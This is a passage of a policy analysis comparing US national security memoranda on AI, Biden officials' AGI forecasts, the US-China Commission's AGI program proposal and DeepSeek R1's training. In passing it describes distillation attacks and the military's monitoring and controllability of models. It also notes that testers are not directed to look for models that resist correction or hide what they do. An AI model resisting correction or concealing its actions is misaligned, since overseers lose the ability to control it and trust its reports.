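The rule is good evidence that officials considered commercial models important enough to plan for the loss of one. They could have adopted it without any belief about AGI, because a military would want the same guarantee for its satellite links.

Trump's approach also affects safety, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model the military is using cannot shut the model down unilaterally. There is a short delay if officials agree with the developer, but the model keeps running if they don't. The approach relies on the government's own operators to notice the problem and act.

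### Distillation

NSPM-11 covers distillation attacks, which NSM-25 does not mention. In such an attack, a rival opens accounts with the developer and trains its own model on the answers it collects from the developer's model, without accessing that model's weights. Securing the data center does not stop this, so the developer has to spot suspicious customers among the legitimate ones.

Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies against "malicious distillation attacks" and other threats. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence, helping to vet employees, and holding joint exercises that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Biden had also ordered help for companies against espionage, so the main change is the addition of distillation, which means training one model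 on another's answers. Adding it implies that officials thought someone could copy much of a model's ability from its answers alone.

### AGI, loss of control and testing

Neither president mentioned AGI or superintelligence in the public text of his memorandum. Trump used the word "frontier" without defining it, and he took his broad definition of AI from the existing statute.

The memorandum comes closest to addressing loss of control in two of its assurance terms. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An agency that took both seriously could better handle a model that misbehaved. But the definitions would apply equally well to an unreliable guidance system, and the memorandum does not direct testers to look for a model that resists correction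 or hides what it is doing.

Nguyen contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body for testing with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. This is broadly right but doesn't distinguish between two kinds of test. Biden had assigned AISI only tests of whether a model would help an attacker or act dangerously once the public has it. He left tests of whether a system works well enough for an agency's own mission to the agencies that would use it. Trump ordered standard methods and a test range for this second kind. He gave the Commerce Department and AISI's successor, CAISI, no role.

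Three days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, he had provided for classified cyber tests of new models. But Biden's instructions to test for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers lapsed with NSM-25. The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace them, though the classified annex, due by September 3, 2026, might do so.

| Subject | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "frontier" | Near the best performance on public benchmarks | No definition |
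| Outlook for AI progress | Likely to continue, for four stated reasons | Rapid, with no reasons |
| AGI | No mention | No mention |
| Loss of control | Tests for autonomous malicious behavior | Systems must be steerable and controllable |
| Tests of public dangers | AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department | No program in the public text |
| Tests for the government's own use | Left to each agency | Standard methods and a test range |
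| Theft | Weights and other technical secrets | Also distillation |
| Computing | Faster permits for data centers and clean power | Secure computing facilities for agencies |
| Talent | Easier entry for skilled foreigners | Special pay and a reserve of outside experts |
| Supplier's power to disable a system | No rule | Forbidden |
| Review of agency guidance | Every year | Every year |

### Burdens and safeguards

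NSM-25 came with a separate framework on how security agencies could use AI. The framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required risk assessments, testing, human oversight and continued monitoring for "high-impact" uses. A chief AI officer could waive these requirements on grounds that included creating an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

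The Trump White House called NSM-25 outdated and claimed that it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The complaint about burdens has some basis, because the framework required new boards, inventories and reviews. But there is little in the text to support the claim about suppliers, since Biden had asked for procurement changes that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive.

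Biden's officials had also argued that rules would speed up adoption. Sullivan compared them to early railroad safety standards, which let trains run faster. CSIS added that clear limits reassure civil servants who would otherwise avoid AI for fear of breaking an unfamiliar rule. Neither side gave figures for how long the reviews took or how many projects they delayed.

The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump rescinded the framework along with NSM-25 without a comparable replacement. EPIC also warns that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. Trump did order a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, so EPIC's first objection is strongest as a complaint that he removed the old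 safeguards before new ones existed. Small Wars Journal considers the bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance unusually clear but notes that no dedicated body enforces them.

Several specialists nevertheless saw more continuity than the White House claimed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break". Horowitz agreed, pointing to the emphasis on human responsibility within the chain of command. He helped write the Biden-era policies, so he has some interest in finding that they survived. Still, the texts support his view on adoption, human responsibility and yearly review, though much less on public safety testing. Horowitz worried most about whether this administration would follow its own rules.

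An audit of Pentagon projects gives some reason for that worry, though the problem began before NSPM-11. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about principles the department adopted in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match those principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although monitoring is half of what Trump's memorandum means by controllability. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

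## Timelines given by Biden officials

Biden's 2023 order and the public text of his 2024 memorandum give no date for AGI. A few of his officials discussed timing, mostly in the administration's last days or after it ended. Ben Buchanan, the former White House special adviser on AI, made the clearest forecast. In an interview published six weeks after Biden left office, he said extraordinarily capable AI systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term.

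### What Buchanan predicted

Buchanan was speaking to the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). The show chose the title, and the most quoted timeline comes from Klein's introduction, not from Buchanan. Klein said that people from AI companies and from government kept telling him AGI was two to three years away, though they had once expected it to take five years or more, and he thought they were right. He used AGI to mean AI that can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people.

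Buchanan's own claim was weaker. He expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, and said he didn't love the term AGI but thought it would fit them. He gave what he called the canonical definition of AGI, a system capable of almost any cognitive task a human can do, and said he did not know that we would "quite see that in the next four years or so". He did expect something like it, with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, better-than-human ability in more or less any intellectual field. When Klein asked if he meant systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan said yes, "or key parts" of those jobs.

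That qualification makes the forecast much easier to fulfill. A system that searches case law and drafts contracts, but leaves strategy and difficult judgments to a lawyer, does key parts of the lawyer's job. Several such systems in different professions might fulfill Buchanan's forecast without coming close to meeting the canonical definition.

Retellings of the interview have also made the dates less precise. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an Understanding AI newsletter article by a former colleague of Klein's, describes Buchanan as believing that transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade. The decade ends at least eleven months after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

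### The evidence behind the forecast

Buchanan based his forecast on "trend lines that looked very clear" from the White House. He didn't say which trends, so outsiders cannot check them as they can check the four driving forces that Biden listed in NSM-25. Buchanan cited the trends in answer to people who dismissed AGI as corporate hype, and stressed that he had not been working for a company when he saw them.

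The companies were one of Buchanan's sources, though. He said that AI lab leaders rarely lobbied him for particular policies, apart from wanting more electricity. They mostly told him that very powerful AI was coming much sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready. A company that needs investors has reasons to say this whether or not it is true. Nobody was paying Buchanan to promote AGI, but some of the people who informed him had a financial interest in it.

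The show's title also suggests that the government had secret knowledge. Buchanan cited no intelligence reports or unreleased models in the interview, though he could not have disclosed classified evidence even if he had seen some. Biden's 2023 order did give officials access to safety test results that the public never saw. But Buchanan could have reached his forecast without secret evidence, since many people outside government had reached similar conclusions from public information.

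Buchanan had mixed incentives. Klein said that many former Biden officials had called him to talk about their achievements, while Buchanan seemed to want to warn people. But a forecast that AGI would arrive under Trump implied that the hardest decisions would fall to Buchanan's successors.

### What Sullivan and Biden said

Sullivan did not choose between fast and slow scenarios in his October 2024 speech. In January 2025 he was more emphatic about AI's importance but still gave no date. On January 13, a reporter asked him to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025) records that he mentioned China and Russia, then said that the most consequential thing happening in the world was the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform it. This is decent evidence of his priorities, because he could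 easily have answered the question by naming only countries.

Five days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased Sullivan as warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the race. In the remarks quoted directly, Sullivan said failure could be "dramatically negative" and mentioned lethal weapons in many more hands, lost jobs and misinformation. He also said he was not "an AI doomer". AI well short of AGI could pose all the dangers he listed.

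In the same article, the reporters recalled that senior Biden officials, speaking on background, admitted to worrying about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said that keeping China from winning mattered more than anything else. The officials were blunter about China in private than in public, but the article mentions no private forecast of AGI.

Sullivan came closest to giving a timeline in August 2025, when he was teaching at Harvard. Nathan Labenz asked him how soon he expected powerful AI in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Sullivan called its arrival within a couple of years "a distinct possibility" that should shape policy, and said he had taken it very seriously in office. But he did not think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about how many obstacles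 remained. He had consulted skeptics, investors and academics as well as the heads of the leading labs. PBS later interviewed him about a Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with Tal Feldman, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration. The essay sets out eight scenarios for competition with China, which suggests he still preferred to plan for several futures.

Biden himself spoke about AI in broad terms. In his farewell address of January 15, 2025, he called it the most consequential technology "of our time, perhaps of all time", as quoted in *President Biden Uses Farewell Address to Warn of Rising Oligarchy*. He hoped it might help end cancer and warned that without safeguards it could threaten people's rights, privacy and work. He also warned about a "tech industrial complex", as CBS News reported, so the passage was partly about the power of technology companies. He came closer to a forecast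 at the United Nations in September 2024, when he predicted more technological change in the next two to ten years than in the previous fifty. That prediction covers all technology, and its longer period runs until 2034.

| Speaker | Date | In office? | Claim | Definition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | September 2024 | Yes | More technological change than in the past 50 years | None; all technology | 2 to 10 years |
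| Sullivan | January 13, 2025 | Yes | AI will transform the world at "breathtaking speed" | None | None |
| Biden | January 15, 2025 | Yes | AI is perhaps the most consequential technology ever | None | None |
| Sullivan | January 18, 2025 | Yes | Mishandling AI could be "dramatically negative" | None | "The next few years", in Axios's paraphrase |
| Buchanan | March 4, 2025 | No | Extraordinarily capable systems are coming | Something like AGI, able to do at least key parts of demanding jobs | A couple of years, quite likely before January 2029 |
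| Sullivan | August 2025 | No | Transformative AI is a distinct possibility | AI that transforms the economy, society and security | Possible within a couple of years, not certain by 2030 |

Both men were out of office when they discussed dates for transformative AI, and may have felt freer to speak. A serving official who forecast AGI within four years would also likely be asked what the government was doing about it, a question Klein put to Buchanan at length.

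In interviews, Buchanan and Sullivan, two of Biden's best-informed advisers, both took short timelines seriously but disagreed about how likely they were. Buchanan thought very capable AI would probably arrive by January 2029, while Sullivan would say only that something like it might. Their views are not independent, since they worked in the same White House and met many of the same company leaders.

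### Why they did not do more

Klein complained that people in AI policy would tell him the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away, then become vague when he asked what to do. Buchanan agreed that Biden had imposed very few constraints on the companies. The closest thing to regulation was the requirement that the top labs share their safety test results. Buchanan said some chief executives estimated that complying took one employee one day.

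Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. Buchanan leaned toward thinking that AI would greatly disrupt work, and he and his colleagues had discussed this with economists in 2023 and 2024. They concluded that the problem would not arrive during Biden's term and that any serious response would need Congress, which was not going to act. Buchanan therefore called the work "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and that he would at least like to see some ideas ready in case the disruption was severe.

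One commenter drew a harsher conclusion in a discussion titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. The commenter argued that officials who really understood the situation would have immediately tried to nationalize or ban the labs' work. The commenter doubted the labs' forecasts, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 justified decisive action. Another objected that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, although particular people and teams inside it might.

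The 10% argument leaves out whether the action would help. As a made-up example, suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Nationalizing the labs might cut that to 5% if the government ran them more carefully, or raise it to 15% if China responded by racing ahead with fewer precautions. An official could accept the 10% and still reject nationalization, so the fact that the administration didn't nationalize anything is weak evidence that its officials didn't believe the forecasts.

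Buchanan's answer was similar. He said that someone can conclude from the trend that a transformative technology is coming soon and still not have a 14-point plan for 2027 and 2028. He thought officials should understand what a policy will do before they adopt it. He made an exception for export controls on advanced chips, which he thought were good under almost any assumptions because they would slow China and give the United States a lead. He hoped the country would use that lead to work on safety and coordination. Biden imposed the first of these controls in October 2022, at some cost to American chip companies, so they are better evidence of conviction than anything Biden said in his farewell address. They don't show that officials expected AGI, because the chips have military and intelligence uses whether or not AGI arrives.

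This answers the commenters better than it answers Klein. The government needs very little confidence to write down what it might do if unemployment among young graduates tripled, far less than it would need to ban a technology, and it loses almost nothing if the problem never comes. Sullivan later recommended much the same approach, telling Labenz that the government should develop rules and tools in advance, then decide when to use them as the technology becomes clearer. By Buchanan's own account, the administration had not yet done this for jobs.

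Sullivan also admitted that preparing this way has limits. He expected Congress to act on AI only after real damage, as it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he said this would leave the country trying to catch up. He preferred to work first on concrete problems such as cyberattacks and job losses, and thought solving them would better prepare officials for existential risks later. Labenz pointed out that this approach depends on the timeline, because officials would have little time to practice on easier problems if AI began to improve itself rapidly within two or three years.

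### The foundation they left

When asked whether the administration had done enough, Buchanan said nobody was claiming to have solved the problem. He said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it.

That explanation fits the last months of the administration better than the earlier ones. Until the summer of 2024, Biden was running for a second term that would have lasted until January 2029, so an official who expected AGI by then had reason to expect it while still in office. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, later a Trump adviser, recalled senior White House staff describing their plans for AI in a second term when he met them in May 2024. Buchanan disputed Andreessen's claim that they planned to leave AI to two or three large companies under government control, but an administration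 seeking reelection would have had plans for its next four years. Buchanan also acknowledged that the institutions were meant to help whoever governed next, "whether it was us or someone else".

Most of what he described did exist, but much of it did not last.

| Part of the foundation | Intended use | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Bring experts into government and test models with developers' consent | Survived under new names, with its appropriation still at $10 million in 2026 |
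| Sharing of safety test results | Show officials where the technology was going | Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025 |
| AI infrastructure order | Speed up permits and power for data centers | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| NSM-25 | Adopt AI with safeguards and help companies protect their secrets | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
| Response to job losses | Help displaced workers | No policy to inherit |

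The institute is the best support for Buchanan's claim. It signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and, as Obernolte said, kept many of its functions under Trump. Trump's officials also had a trained team of testers from their first day.

The rest was easy to undo because Biden had relied on executive orders and memoranda. Only Congress could have made it last, and Buchanan was probably right that Congress would not have passed much. But the administration also started late. It issued NSM-25 three months before leaving, and Buchanan conceded that this left little time to build on it. Sullivan said in the January 13 briefing that officials had worked on the AI Diffusion Framework's export controls for about a year. They published the controls in Biden's last week, with a 120-day comment period so that Trump's team could decide what to do.

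The Biden administration laid a foundation in security and testing, but that foundation had little legal support and did not extend to the labor market, even though Buchanan expected large effects there. One would expect this from an administration in which a few specialists believed in short timelines but most of the government did not organize its work around them.

### The forecasts in late 2026

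OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support Buchanan's most specific prediction, that more powerful AI would make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. He was less accurate about where the danger would be greatest. He worried most about old power systems and mainframes, and thought personal devices were safer because they receive regular security updates, but Astra broke into modern browser software and a protected operating system. Regular updates do not protect against a flaw that nobody has reported, although they shorten the time an attacker can use it once it is reported. Buchanan also expected AI to help defenders write safer code and detect intruders, but tests of a model's attacking skill cannot confirm this.

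He also correctly predicted that his successors would have to decide whether testing should stay voluntary and whether to remove safeguards on military AI to move faster. By September 2026, Trump had kept testing voluntary and had rescinded Biden's framework for AI in national security.

The main forecast is harder to judge. Finding flaws and writing exploits are key parts of a security researcher's job, so Astra arguably already meets Buchanan's description in that profession. However, he predicted the same kind of ability across nearly every intellectual field and gave no test for when a system had reached it. By late 2026, a supporter could say the forecast had come true early, while a critic could insist on an AI that does almost any cognitive task. Buchanan never promised such an AI, so his forecast will be difficult to refute even after January 2029.

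Sullivan's statement is still harder to test, because transformative AI may have been a distinct possibility in 2025 even if it has not arrived by 2030. If he had said 30%, a single outcome would not prove him wrong either, but listeners could have compared his number with Buchanan's and with the effort the government was making.

Klein's version will be the easiest to check because he described an observable ability and gave the shortest timeline. Three years from his interview is March 2028, ten months before Trump's term ends.

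## The US-China Commission's call for an AGI program

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its annual report on November 19, 2024, two months before Buchanan left office. In the first of its 32 recommendations, the commission called on Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during World War II.

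The proposal is not evidence of what Biden or Trump believed, but the executive branch's response to it is.

### The definition and the tools

According to MeriTalk, the Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that they would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that worked as well as ordinary professionals might meet the first requirement, but to meet the second it would have to beat the best mathematician and the best trial lawyer. The second requirement goes well beyond Buchanan's canonical definition and is closer to superintelligence. In a government program, a contractor could claim success by meeting the first requirement while Congress thought it was paying for the second.

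The Commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-center companies. Agencies can normally commit only funds that Congress has already approved, often for one year at a time. If a company must borrow $10 billion for a data center that takes three years to build, a one-year contract does little to reassure its bank. A government promise to buy $3 billion of computing a year for five years would more than cover the loan. The longer commitment is riskier for the government, which may owe cancellation fees if the company falls behind or its chips become outdated.

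The Commission also asked Congress to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, then orders with the lower "DO" rating, then ordinary ones. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs, such as nuclear missile submarines. If a factory can make 100 large transformers a year, and a DX-rated data-center project orders 70, a DO-rated Navy base orders 20, and electric utilities order 40, the utilities get only 10. A rating changes who gets scarce equipment but does not increase the supply, and it does not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the leading AI chips.

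The recommendation includes no cost estimate, no date for AGI, and no provision for safety tests or for protecting the finished models from theft. Commissioners did not have to take the money from any other program, so it was easy for them to make the recommendation.

### The advocates

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the case for the program to Reuters. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was racing toward AGI. ThePrint reports that he called energy infrastructure a significant bottleneck for training large models. He suggested faster data center permits as one way for government and companies to work together. That is a sensible idea, but it doesn't require a Manhattan Project-style program, and it was not one of the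 two tools in the recommendation.

OpenAI, which had published its own proposals for US AI strategy the week before, also wanted more government funding. Palantir sells AI software to the military, and OpenAI was an obvious candidate for the contracts. These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond Helberg's word, though they don't make him wrong.

Two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) the following February. Kuiken had worked in Congress for two decades, including as national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The idea therefore had support outside the technology industry, from people with experience in both parties.

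### The evidence about China

The journalist Garrison Lovely called the Commission's evidence for a US-China race to AGI threadbare, and the public record mostly supports him. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's claim that the two countries were "neck and neck". But that claim covered critical and emerging technologies in general, with the lead depending on the technology, and it doesn't show whether Beijing was trying to build AGI.

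The Commission had also heard testimony about more immediate uses of AI. At a February 2024 hearing, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the research organization RAND discussed how China's military might use generative AI to manipulate opinion online. Such a campaign would be harmful, but it would not require AGI, so interest in one does not indicate a program to build AGI.

Specialists who later examined Chinese policy described different goals. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts Washington's talk of a "race to AGI" with Beijing's focus on economic and industrial uses. China wanted AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, such as manufacturing, health care and agriculture. Its support included an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that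 the goal of Chinese policymakers was not to achieve AGI.

China's heavy spending on AI is therefore weak evidence for Helberg's claim, since a government that only wanted better factories would spend heavily too.

The case for a race is stronger if it rests on Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said before the Commission's report that his company was aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced the same goal in early 2025. China could reach AGI first through a private lab even if no official had planned it. Official aims can also change. A November 2026 bulletin, listed on USCC's *Research* page, describes proposed Chinese restrictions on exporting frontier AI models. The Chinese government presumably thinks the models are valuable, though it might want to keep them at home for industrial or military reasons.

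The Commission has had trouble finding out what China intends. In late July 2026, Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account, quotes the analyst Denis Simon, who said Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Chinese technology executives so have little to gain from speaking to it candidly. Poor access is a reason to be uncertain about China's plans, but it does not justify assuming the most alarming one.

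### How close is the Manhattan Project comparison?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 prices. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' combined planned investment for the year at $725 billion. At that rate, they would spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project in about 18 days. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the gap is far too large for that to change the comparison.

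Adjusting only for inflation understates how much the bomb cost the country. The project's total cost, spread over several years, was just under 1% of one year's national output. The same share of the US economy in 2026 would be around $280 billion, still well under half of what the four companies planned to invest. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says the build-out is rapid enough to raise questions about how the country should share the wealth it produces, including through government stakes in AI companies. The bomb project produced no profits, so it did not raise these questions.

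| | Manhattan Project | AI development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Federal government | Private investors and customers |
| Secrecy | Even Vice President Truman was not told what it was for | Companies sell their models to the public and keep many methods secret |
| Goal | A working atomic bomb | Commercial products, and at some companies AGI |
| Proof of success | A test explosion in July 1945 | No agreed test for AGI |
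| Customer | The US military | Consumers, businesses and governments |

The biggest problem with the comparison to the Manhattan Project is that AGI has commercial customers and the atomic bomb had none. No company in 1942 would have built a bomb for the market, so there would have been no American bomb without federal money. In 2026, several companies were already using their investors' money to try to build AGI or something close to it. A federal program would have to add something these companies could not buy themselves.

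Even in 2026, the government could offer some things that private investment did not, such as faster permits, intelligence about spies and access to classified data. It could also pay for safety research that earns no revenue. The DX rating could help too, since money alone might not move a company up the waiting list for transformers. Large contracts were harder to justify for companies that already had hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. The argument for them was somewhat better in November 2024, when the investment boom was smaller and the Commission could not be sure it would continue.

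The analogy better fits how the government would organize the work. The Army hired companies such as DuPont to build and run much of the Manhattan Project, and the Commission likewise wanted the government to pay companies. A supporter could also argue that "Manhattan Project-like" referred only to urgency and scale.

The Manhattan Project is also a warning that a race can continue after one side learns it has no serious competitor. American scientists began the project because they feared a German bomb. That fear was reasonable in 1942, when underestimating Germany could have lost the war. In late 1944, investigators who followed the Allied armies into Europe found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, yet the American work went on.

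### Would a crash program provoke China?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They took powerful AI and competition with China seriously, but argued that advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI assume rivals would accept a lasting American advantage or the risk of losing control of the technology. They thought rivals would be more likely to sabotage the program, by means ranging from stealing secrets and corrupting training runs to bombing data centers, which are too large to hide.

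A public campaign to convince Americans that AGI is close could also convince Beijing, and so make Chinese sabotage of an American program more likely. To use invented numbers, if Beijing believed the program had a 20% chance of giving the United States permanent dominance, it might calculate that sabotage would cut that chance to 10% but carry a 5% risk of war. Sabotage would then look worthwhile if Beijing considered permanent American dominance more than half as bad as the war. If Beijing gave the program only a 2% chance of success, sabotage that halved it would reduce the chance by one percentage point. With the same risk of war, Beijing would have to consider dominance more than five times as bad as the war.

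Hendrycks and his coauthors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They wanted states to rely on it while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening their own industries. Its weakness is that each side must recognize when the other has gone too far. This is harder than recognizing a missile launch, because a training run for AGI may look just like one for a better chatbot.

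The objection also applies to private companies. If OpenAI were about to build a system that would give the United States permanent dominance, China would have much the same reason to stop it whether Congress or investors had funded it. A military program would still be more provocative, because Beijing would know who meant to control the system, and there would be no chance that the company would sell it.

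### What Washington did with the idea

*Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, an analysis by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that lawmakers often do not act on the Commission's proposals. Congress did not create the AGI program. It took a much smaller step in the defense policy act that Trump signed in December 2025, which ordered the Pentagon to form a committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, was heading. A study committee costs little, so Congress could have created it merely out of curiosity about AGI.

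The executive branch adopted the Commission's Manhattan Project comparison more readily than its proposed AGI program. In April 2025, when the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites that might host data centers, Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project". The comparison came naturally because the department runs laboratories that grew out of the original project. But Wright applied it to AI dominance instead of AGI, and a country could claim dominance by selling the most chips or having the most data centers. Trump's Genesis Mission order later used the same comparison for AI in science. Helberg, who had helped propose the Commission's program, joined the administration in October 2025 as an under secretary of state. None of this amounted to a government program to build AGI, so their use of the phrase is poor evidence that Trump's officials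 shared the Commission's forecast.

The Commission's own priorities also changed. In November 2025, its top recommendation was a new economic statecraft agency that would combine the enforcement of export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The Commission also proposed a national effort to lead in quantum technology by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the Commission's claim that whoever leads in quantum and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", but this is not a forecast of AGI. None of the ten priority recommendations made public that year revived the AGI program, though commissioners put a recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, in a classified annex.

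In March 2026, a Commission research group repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in the glossary of USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). The paper mainly argued that when Chinese manufacturers use cheap, open AI models, they produce industrial data that Chinese developers can use to improve the next models. Because open models need less computing power to deploy, limits on training compute may not stop this. If that is right, the United States could win a race to AGI and still fall behind in robots and manufacturing, unless the AGI was good enough to make up for that.

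The annual report of November 18, 2026, followed the same line. Its two technology chapters, listed in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), cover China's use of data and its attempt to control the whole chain of AI production, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main AI proposals:

- independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure
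- clearer disclosure of where a model comes from
- proof from exporters of advanced AI chips that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans need

Kuiken, by then the Commission's vice chair, had told Reuters in August that a national data strategy was its most important recommendation.

The commissioners may have changed their minds about AGI, but there are simpler explanations. They choose new subjects for each report, Helberg had left, and companies were now spending far more than any program Congress was likely to fund. The Commission also found that China still had much less computing power, mainly because of US export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). That made keeping the controls look more urgent than starting a crash program.

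Two days after the Commission's report, a joint investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised similar concerns. It found that American businesses already widely used Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. Its first group of recommendations was to "Build the American Alternative", meaning a competitive open model at a price businesses would pay. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won both chambers that month had mostly promised oversight of AI companies, chip sales and data centers.

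## Official reactions to DeepSeek R1

Two months after the US-China Commission warned that Beijing was racing toward AGI, a model from a private Chinese company surprised Washington. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with ties to a hedge fund, released R1 in the week of Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In mathematics it did about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and news reports put its cost at under $6 million. On January 27, 2025, US stocks lost over $1 trillion. Meyer (2025) wrote that DeepSeek seemed to have "blindsided" the Trump administration as well as investors.

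Officials had to explain how a company with restricted access to chips had come so close to the leading American AI companies. DeepSeek might have found more efficient methods, copied an American model, or spent far more than people thought. If it had found more efficient methods, others would soon catch up in the same way, but if it had copied a model or hidden its spending, the American lead was safer than it looked.

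### What DeepSeek built and what it spent

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general-purpose language model that it had released in December 2024. To teach V3 to reason, it used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

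(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. R1-Zero, an early version trained only this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on one of the coding tests (53.3% against 61.7%). DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

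The widely cited cost figure was for V3, not R1. DeepSeek published it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a month before the market fell. It released R1's training cost only in September 2025, with a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. Both figures are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
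| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: handling longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The first three rows add up to the reported $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that this figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips.

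By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, V3's training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

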